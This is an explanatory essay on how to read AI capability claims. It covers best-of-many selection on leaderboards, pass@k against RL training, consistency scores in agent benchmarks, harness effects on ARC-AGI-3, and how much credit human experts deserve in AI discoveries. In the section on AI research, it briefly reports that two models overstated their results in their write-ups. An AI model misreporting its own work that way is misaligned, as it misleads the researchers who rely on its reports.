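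The best score among many attempts can reflect real quality, measurement error, or both. If a novelist asks for ten openings and picks the one she likes best, the differences between them are real. If ten identical thermometers give slightly different readings of the same temperature, the highest reading has the largest upward error. Choosing among versions of an AI model usually involves both real differences and error. Suppose ten versions differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the test adds random error of the same size. The best observed score will be about 22 points above the average, but the version that earned it will be only about 11 points better than average, so its lead will shrink by about half on a retest.

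### Choosing among versions of a model

This calculation was central to a public dispute about Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, which companies advertise. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models are on the leaderboard.

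The paper estimates the effect by simulating a company that draws versions from a bell curve and publishes the best. It gives the gain as about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from ten in another. The two figures cannot come from the same curve, since extra draws never lower the expected best. In an experiment on the real site, the same model entered twice under different names received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

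LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulated gains depended entirely on a spread that Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that it shrinks to zero as new votes come in after release. It also noted that the error margins of the two identical entries overlapped, and argued that helping companies find their best model is a good thing.

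LMArena is right about the simulation and the overlap, but overlapping margins do not answer the complaint, because a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this random error. The margins in the experiment were about 20 points either way. If they are the usual 95 per cent intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average until new votes corrected it. LMArena's smaller figure is compatible with this, since more votes mean less error. LMArena promised to mark a company's scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in, if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. This addresses the luck in the winning score, but not another problem that Singh and colleagues raised, which is that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

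Outsiders rarely know how many versions a company tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) ask how many hidden versions there could be before luck could explain a published lead. The number depends on how similar the versions are. Near-copies tend to do well or badly on the same questions, so they give a company fewer chances to be lucky. In their examples, 27 related versions had the same effect as 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

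They then applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed sets of questions. One lead near the top would not be convincing if the company had tried even three versions, while another held up under every correction they showed. But of the 394 leads of one model over the next, 391 were too small to be statistically meaningful even if the company had tried only one version, so hidden selection matters only for the few larger leads.

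### Real limits or lucky guesses?

Pass@k measures what someone with a selector could get out of a system. Some researchers also use it, with k in the hundreds or thousands, to find the limits of what a model can do. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) argues that if a model never finds a solution in a vast number of runs, the problem is probably beyond its abilities.

The dispute is about a common form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. Models improve greatly on mathematics and programming this way. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether models also learn to solve anything new. They compared trained models with the "base" models they were trained from. The trained models did better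 on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On one mathematics test, a base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a model find its existing solutions more often but does not give it new ones.

A model that does worse on a single attempt can do better when only the best of many attempts counts. Suppose a base model has a 20 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while a trained version always solves 60 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained version leads by 60 per cent to 20 on one attempt. With sixteen attempts at each problem, the base model solves about 97 per cent of them at least once, and the trained version still solves 60 per cent.

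But a base model might also overtake by guessing. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, point out that any chance of success above zero eventually takes pass@k to 100 per cent as k grows. They tested a base model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values, and it "solved" all of them within 8,192 runs. Random picks among those values would solve a given problem within 100 tries about 97 per cent of the time. Guessing works even better on multiple-choice tests, so *INFUSER* (2026) leaves them out of its large-k comparisons. Answers in the American competition AIME, which is often used in this dispute, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time.

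Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Of 25 school-level problems that the base model solved less than 5 per cent of the time, 24 had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. So did 5 of the 6 hardest AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. The same overtaking occurred in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests. These results are good evidence that guessing does not explain the whole effect, though the hand checks cover few problems.

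Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, made the check systematic by counting a run as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every k up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier tests, and it showed no improvement on a third, which included many physics problems. Another AI model judged the reasoning and made mistakes. Accepting flawed reasoning would mostly have helped the base model, so such errors cannot easily explain the trained model's lead. However, the judge could have produced that lead by rejecting valid but clumsy reasoning from the base model.

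Like *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Dragoi and colleagues use thresholds. They propose measuring the share of problems a model solves at least a given fraction of the time. Across five kinds of problem that differed from the training material, their base model solved 15 per cent of the problems at least one time in five, and 1 per cent at least four times in five. For the best trained model, the figures were 34 and 23 per cent. The researchers also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of these shares, and that the weight shifts towards the lowest success rates as k grows. At very large k, pass@k therefore provides almost no information about reliability.

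Later experiments have supported both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and found that the base model could solve every one within 64 runs. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which training taught a model to choose between two methods it already knew, while models that knew only one method did not discover the other. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper calls this result decisive, but the drop in pass@64 may amount to one problem, since solving 20 and then 19 problems out of 30 would give the same figures.

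By contrast, *h1* (2025) trained a model on chains of problems that gradually got longer, and the trained model stayed well ahead of the original even at k = 128. Ordinary training on the single problems did not achieve this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why the order of problems matters. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce. A little guidance from a teacher on problems at the edge of the model's ability produces the first successes, which training can then build on.

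In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) found a gain from reinforcement learning on questions where an agent must look up one fact before it can search for the next. Within 64 runs, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 questions and the base agent solved 77. The trained agent solved five that the base agent missed, and missed one that the base agent solved. If training had made no difference, a split at least that favourable would happen by chance about one time in nine. There was no gain in mathematics, which the training had not covered.

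Failure in all 64 runs is also weaker evidence than it seems that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each run will fail all 64 about half the time. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) adds that a model may have all the skills a problem requires without ever having combined them in a single run, in which case training can still enable it to solve the problem.

Short training on ordinary mathematics problems seems mainly to make existing solutions more frequent, while longer or better-ordered training sometimes adds new ones. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes how far training can teach completely new skills as still unclear. The answer matters less for typical performance than the intensity of the dispute suggests. On the 29 problems that the base model could solve within 64 runs, its average success rate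 on a single run was 23.5 per cent, so a user who asked once would usually have got a wrong answer. The trained model got all 29 right, but they were chosen for that reason, so its success rate on a fresh run is probably lower.

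## How far do AI systems' usual runs fall short of their best?

The gap between a system's best run and its usual ones depends heavily on the system and the task. In large-scale tests in 2026, the strongest model did nearly as well every time on easy questions as it did at its best. Another model completed 94 per cent of business tasks at least once in 20 tries, but only 13 per cent every time.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

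*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each made up of an original and three variants with the same logic but different names, wording or pictures. The researchers, from Google and Google DeepMind, gave each model every question six times and allowed no tools.

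Their strictest score, family pass^4, estimates the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four runs each, or 16 right answers in a row. For a question that the model answers correctly c times out of six, the estimate is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4). The researchers multiply the scores of the four questions, then average the results over all families. A model that gives 23 right answers out of 24 in a family scores only 33 per cent, because only 5 of the 15 possible groups of four runs on the missed question avoid the mistake.

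| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent of single answers right, and in every family they got at least one of 16 answers right. But their family pass^4 averaged only 85.8 per cent. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models usually fail these questions because they use their ability inconsistently, rather than because they lack it.

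By contrast, the pass@4 and pass^4 scores of the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, differ by only 0.4 points, so it gets almost every question either right every time or wrong every time. It hardly ever solves about 11 of the 544 questions, and these are enough to explain nearly all of the 7.6 per cent that it loses on family pass^4. Running it again on these questions would not help. It can solve very similar questions in the same families, but that does not show that it can solve the ones it fails.

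Across all 18 models, about half of the loss came from questions a model never got right in six runs, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model, was erratic. It solved 84 per cent of questions at least once in four runs, but only 53 per cent in all four.

Kelly and colleagues support their reading with the finding that a model that fails one question is only slightly more likely to fail the others in the same family, which makes a missing general skill less likely. But different models tend to fail the same question. In one family of four spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 runs, while the other three variants together produced only 11 failures. Something about that variant's picture or wording was hard for models, even though the researchers had checked that its logic was the same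 as the others'.

About 73 per cent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects. Another 8 per cent came from answering the familiar version of a question, for example giving the textbook answer to a riddle after the researchers had changed its key condition. (An AI model did this sorting, and a second one agreed with it on the cause 84 per cent of the time.)

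More computation before answering improved models' consistency much more on text than on pictures. Moving Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its family pass^4 from 55 to 98 per cent on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on vision. Even the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was less consistent at low effort. It still solved 97.9 per cent of questions at least once in four runs, but its family pass^4 fell from 92.4 to 74.3 per cent. The figures in the table come from each model's highest tested setting, so people who use a lower one should expect more variation.

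All these scores overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the test includes only questions that some model got wrong. At least one of five models had to get an original question wrong at least once in four runs, and at least one of seven had to get each variant wrong. If one everyday easy question in 20 were as error-prone as these and GPT-6.2 Astra got all the others right, its error rate on everyday questions would be about 0.1 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent on the test.

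Of the 18 tested models, 16 came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions, so the selection was less unfair to them than it sounds. However, the researchers used some of the tested models' answers when they checked the questions and dropped one variant from each family. If no variant had a flaw, they usually dropped the one that models found easiest.

### Similar averages, opposite behaviour

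The pass^k score comes from tau-bench, a 2024 test in which an AI agent serves the customers of an airline or an online shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database, and it succeeds only if the database ends up in the intended state. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built a similar but larger test, Thinkingbox-Bench, with 507 tasks from retail, travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. Eighteen models attempted each task 20 times.

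| | Average run | At least once in 20 | All 20 times | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% | 334 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 408 |

Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 17.60 per cent for Kimi-K3, but they calculated it with the observed-rate shortcut, which overstates the result by giving 36 per cent credit for a task solved in 19 of 20 runs. Kimi-K3 solved 68 of the 507 tasks, or 13.4 per cent, in all 20 runs. The table uses counts of this kind throughout.

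Claude Opus 5 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on all three measures, but its lead shrank from 8 points on the average run to 2 points when every run had to succeed. Among the 18 models, GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the average run, second when every run had to succeed and eleventh when one success was enough. A buyer who saw only the best of 20 runs would rank it below models that are far less dependable.

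GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 closely resemble the patchy and steady agents, respectively, in the previous section. Their average scores differ by less than the margin of error, but GPT-6 Astra either always solved or always failed 378 of the tasks, compared with only 99 for Kimi-K3. A company could find out which tasks GPT-6 Astra handles and give the rest to staff, but with Kimi-K3, staff would have to check nearly everything.

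Kimi-K3's occasional successes are hard to exploit in business tasks because failures often look like successes. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models and found that in 81 per cent, the agent had ended the conversation cleanly after calling a tool that changes records. In 67 per cent, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. Picking out the good runs would require the hidden answer key, which a company does not have. The researchers also reset the database before each attempt, which a company can't do after refunding the wrong customer.

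Developers can still use rare successes for training. Li and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, by rewarding it for successful runs on tasks separate from the 507 used for testing. Its average success rate on the test tasks rose from 51.7 to 60.8 per cent.

Some of the variation in this test comes from the simulated customer, played by another AI model that words its replies differently each time. Real customers also vary, so this makes the test a better guide to ordinary use, but it means the 20 runs are not exact repeats. An automatic audit flagged 6.3 per cent of the simulated customer's follow-up messages as contradicting the known facts or adding important unsupported ones, though human reviewers upheld only about half of the flags they sampled. The tasks are synthetic and allow only one correct final state, and Li and colleagues do not claim that the tasks represent office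 work in general.

### Does consistency improve along with accuracy?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied how reliability has changed over time by testing 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 questions from GAIA, a test for assistants that can browse the web and run code, and 26 airline tasks from tau-bench. (The original airline set had 50 tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24.)

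The study uses twelve measures in four groups. Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources. Robustness covers how success rates change when the researchers reword the instructions, change data formats or make tools fail. Predictability covers whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does.

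Outcome consistency is the measure closest to the gap between best and usual runs. If p is the share of runs on a task that succeed, the task scores

(2p − 1)²

and the researchers average this over all tasks. The score is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. Four successes in five give only 0.36. An agent that always fails therefore counts as perfectly consistent, which is deliberate, because the measure is meant to separate consistency from accuracy. On the Thinkingbox tasks, GPT-6 Astra would score at least 0.75, since all its runs agreed on three-quarters of them. Five runs are rather few for this formula. An agent that succeeds or fails at random, like a coin toss, would average 0.2 and not 0.

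Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models. Their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose a lot. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA. Newer models' confidence matched their success noticeably better, and they broke fewer rules, but consistency changed little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

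Part of this lag may come from how consistency is measured. An agent that always fails a task scores 1 for consistency. If a newer version solves the task half the time, its score falls to 0, and it returns to 1 only when the agent always succeeds. New abilities often appear first as occasional successes, so rapid progress on hard tasks can hold consistency down or even reduce it. Comparing the trends is also imprecise, because a point of accuracy isn't equivalent to a point on a combined reliability score.

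In response to the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway, Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds for a model that is always right, but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. When agents make mistakes, two with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictable their failures are, as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 do.

The study probably understates how much runs vary in ordinary use. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, which removes most of the deliberate randomness from its output. They also used only one harness (the software that gives a model its tools and passes on its actions) for each test. The sample of 26 airline tasks is also small.

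The gap may be narrowing in newer models, at least on easy questions. In Kelly and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra had a pass@4 of 98.0 per cent and a pass^4 of 94.9 per cent. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had 97.9 and 97.5 per cent. The newer model's best was no better, but its usual runs nearly matched it. The margins of error are about two points, so this result is only suggestive.

### Would people do any better?

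The more runs there are, the harder it is for a person or a machine to succeed at every one. Someone who does a job correctly 99 per cent of the time has an 82 per cent chance of doing it 20 times in a row without a mistake. At 95 per cent, that chance falls to 36 per cent. A system can therefore have a low pass^20, which measures how often all 20 runs succeed, and still have a success rate that many employers would accept. Scores for different numbers of runs are also not comparable.

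Of the three groups, only Kelly and colleagues collected human answers. Four people tried each original question once, with pen and paper but no calculator. On the 136 questions the researchers kept, 90.8 per cent of the answers were right. Twelve of the 18 models did better on a single run, although the researchers had chosen questions that trip up models. They had also dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people solved, so a new group of people would probably score somewhat lower.

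All four people were right on 86 of the 136 questions, or 63 per cent. This resembles a human pass^4, and only two of the 18 models had a lower pass^4. But the figure comes from four different people, and one capable person answering four times would probably be more consistent.

If a person had a 90.8 per cent chance of getting each answer right, regardless of the others, they would get 16 in a row right only 21 per cent of the time. This is a rough estimate of human family pass^4, and the true figure is likely to be higher because mistakes tend to cluster on particular questions. The same calculation for GPT-6.2 Astra gives 70 per cent, well below its actual 92.4 per cent.

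Li and colleagues compare the models with one another, not with human support staff. Rabanser and colleagues mention that people typically get more than 90 per cent of GAIA's questions right, but this accuracy figure doesn't show whether the same person would succeed each time.

Repeated tests are harder to run on people than on models, because someone who has just counted the mugs remembers the answer, while a model starts each run afresh. Researchers could get round this by using families of similar questions and giving a person a different variant each day. People also make mistakes on different kinds of task from models. Before the researchers removed the harder questions, people were most accurate on vision (84 per cent) and least accurate on mathematical and symbolic tasks (76 per cent), the reverse of the order for models. An office that replaced a clerk with an equally accurate AI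 system would still have to learn to look for mistakes in different tasks.

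## How much of an AI result is owed to the experts and tools around it?

An office that adopts an AI system also has to choose the software around it, called a harness, and that choice alone can greatly change the results. In September 2026 ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation that designs tests of general intelligence, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. The games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. The model's best score was 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

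### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model computes before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
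| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort levels, but the gap between the harnesses is almost as large when both run at maximum effort. At low effort, it reaches 80 points. The 99.9 per cent run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The harnesses differ in what information they carry over from one move to the next. The standard harness carries over only the notes the model wrote. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and when the record of a game grows too long, it replaces it with a summary.

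OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletion, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much output.

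The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. Sol had the same kind of memory in OpenAI's experiment and still scored only 38.3 per cent, although on a different set of games. The better harness let Astra use an ability that Sol mostly lacked. The article is right that many outlets, including The Next Web by its own admission, were wrong to compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol earned that score with the standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

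ARC Prize now reports both scores because they serve different purposes. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface so that models can be compared fairly. The Provider Adapter tests how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex use both memory settings, so the higher score comes from conditions closer to those that users of these products ordinarily have.

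Some harnesses give a model much more help than a better memory. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, warns that designers can raise a score by writing human strategies for these games into the software, without making the model better at anything else. One specialised harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another game.

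### Who steered the search?

Experts can also pass their knowledge to a model through written instructions. Anthropic gave Claude a prompt of roughly 16,000 words, up to 12,500 hours of computing on high-end Nvidia chips, and established open-source design tools to design small proteins that attach to a chosen target, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. Two outside firms then made and tested the designs, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports. Given this support, a laboratory that sends Claude a one-line request should not expect the same proteins.

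A discovery that Anthropic announced in September 2026 was harder to assess. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the work as autonomous, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that they identified 3,500 candidate systems involving reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and narrowed them to 20. Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) reports that one agent noticed a row of repeated sequences by eye. The pattern resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

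Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, then said this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had been sharing that work with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, according to CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to a New York Times story that The Irish Times also published as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

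Anthropic's reply, if correct, rules out copying through those two routes, but it does not address Mestre's suspicion about steering. The Copenhagen team's earlier discovery does not show that Claude had help, since two groups searching similar databases can find the same thing. How much the agents did themselves depends on what "high-level direction" meant. Agents told only to look for unusual enzymes would have done nearly all the work, but agents told to look for repeated DNA next to reverse transcriptases would have been given most of the answer. The exact instructions and a log of everything people told the agents during the search would largely settle the question.

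### How many problems did the AI systems try?

In mathematics, a referee or a proof checker can establish that a proof is right without knowing who guided the work. Finding out how often AI systems succeed is much harder. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, how much computing power they used, the human help and how much of the answer was already in the literature. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, he describes the record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

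On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems on which mathematicians had made no progress for at least a decade. It said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems and failed. At $2,000 per attempt, solving ten problems out of 20 would mean a success rate of 50% and a cost of $4,000 per solution, while solving ten out of 1,000 would mean a success rate of 1% and a cost of $200,000 per solution.

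Several studies do give the number of problems tried. Quanta Magazine reports that Tao and three colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, on 67 problems. The system slightly improved on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on 8. The mathematicians chose the problems and learned to write better prompts as they went.

Other studies have used the hundreds of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind took 700 conjectures that the site listed as open. An AI system screened candidate solutions before human experts evaluated them. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the study counted 13 of the 700 as addressed, but for eight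 of these the system had only found an existing solution in the literature. The other five solutions seemed to be new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts four open problems as solved autonomously.

Dividing 13 by 700 gives 1.9 per cent, but this counts solutions found in old papers as well as new ones. Counting only new solutions gives 0.6 or 0.7 per cent. Even that is not a success rate for open problems in general, since "open" on the site may mean only that nobody had noticed a solution. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that an earlier model located published solutions to ten problems that the site did not mark as solved. The problems also vary hugely in difficulty. Bloom has said that many of the ones AI systems solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques.

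*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tried to fix this by choosing 68 of the most interesting and difficult conjectures in advance. Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and no human guidance. A success was a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. The models could search an offline library of 476,000 papers and hand work to subagents. Neither feature had improved accuracy in an earlier test on other conjectures, so elaborate tools do not always help.

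Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which brought the total number of conjectures Astra resolved to five. Astra resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but the other three in only a third to a half of attempts. It made 172 attempts on 56 more conjectures and resolved none. All this cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per resolved conjecture, compared with roughly $10,000 in the main test.

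Another project, First Proof, tests AI systems on research problems that the contributors have solved without publishing the answers. In the first round, in February 2026, companies ran their own systems with varying amounts of human help. OpenAI relied on experts' feedback to judge that at least five of its ten attempts were probably right. In the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves. Counting the best of four systems' solutions to each problem, seven of the ten problems received a passing grade.

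| | Tried | Solved | Who chose the problems | Who or what checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Erdős study | 700 | 4 or 5 | Taken from Bloom's list | AI screening, then experts |
| FrontierMath Erdős (GPT-6 Astra) | 68 | 2 | Bloom | Lean |
| First Proof, second round | 10 | 7 | Mathematicians who had solved them | Expert referees |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Undisclosed | 10 | OpenAI | Lean |

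These rates apply only to the time they were measured. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers addressing 372 open problems. Again, the number of problems attempted was not given.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. The earlier record for a whole year was four. No AI company chose the 100 problems, so the count is strong evidence that mathematics has changed. It doesn't give a success rate for AI systems, because nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts they made on each problem. If ten groups each ran a hundred attempts on every problem, the 32 solutions came out of 100,000 attempts. The count resembles a pass@k score in which k is unknown and probably large.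 It also covers famous problems, which attract far more effort than a typical research question.

### Taking the expert away

Some tests of AI research measure what agents do without help. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with no human help along the way. In March the figure was 23 per cent. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code that serves models to users.

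"Unaided" here means that the agents carried out a task without help, but an expert still decided which tasks to hand over. OpenAI's researchers presumably learn which jobs the agents do badly and keep those for themselves, so part of the rise since March could come from better choices by the researchers. The rise could also understate the agents' progress, if researchers have begun to trust them with harder jobs. A newcomer without this experience might get a different success rate from the same agents.

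Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) removed more of the expert's contribution by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. Despite running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their scores don't show whether they could have invented it.

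*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a similar weakness. The agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the questions' original authors rejected both results. One training method and two research questions are a small sample, and AI systems have improved since. Still, the difference from mathematics makes sense. In FrontierMath Erdős, Lean rejects a bad proof immediately and the model can try again. Much of AI research has no such checker, so somebody has to notice when an experiment doesn't support its conclusion, and this is a large part of what the expert contributes in many demonstrations.

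### Dividing the credit

To measure these contributions directly, researchers would need to compare four conditions on the same kinds of task: the model alone, an expert alone, an expert with the model, and a novice with the model. Suppose the results were as follows.

| Condition | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 20 |
| Expert alone | 30 |
| Expert with model | 60 |
| Novice with model | 25 |

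The model is worth 30 extra tasks to an expert, and the expert is worth 40 extra tasks to the model. A novice adds only 5, so most of what the expert adds comes from expertise and not just from having a person present. A company that advertised the 60 would be describing a result that novices could expect less than half as often. (Trials with ordinary users supply real figures for this last condition.)

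In this imaginary example, the expert and the model would have solved 44 per cent of the tasks (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) if they had worked separately, their successes had been independent, and a perfect checker had accepted whichever answer was right. The other 16 points of their joint 60 per cent come from collaboration, for example when the expert corrects a promising but flawed attempt.

Dividing credit for the 60 tasks between the expert and the model requires a convention. Game theorists often use the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. The model adds 20 tasks if it joins first and 30 if it joins second, for an average of 25. The expert adds 30 if first and 40 if second, for an average of 35. These shares add up to 60, but they apply only to this expert, this model and these tasks.

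A fair comparison needs the same time limit, number of attempts and harness in every condition, and graders who do not know which condition produced an answer. Researchers also have to assign tasks to people at random, because nobody can come fresh to the same problem twice. *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) presents a workflow that produced results on three long-standing problems, and reports that the same underlying system failed on two of them without the workflow. But the runs with and without it took place under different operating conditions, which may explain some of the difference.

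Existing tests usually cover only one or two of the four conditions. First Proof's second round measured models alone. Its contributors had all solved the problems they contributed, so experts alone had a 100 per cent success rate by design, which does not show how other experts would do.

A result achieved with help is still a real result of the combined team, and that may be all that matters to someone who wants a theorem or a medicine. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the right field might have matched any one of the results in a few months. His team was not expert in many of those fields and needed only a day or two. Ravi Vakil of Stanford University, whose group developed a proof in conversation with Google's models, could not say whether the key idea came from the people or the model. The proof is equally useful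 either way. Who deserves the credit matters when someone else wants to know whether they could get a similar result, because they may have the same model but not the same colleagues.

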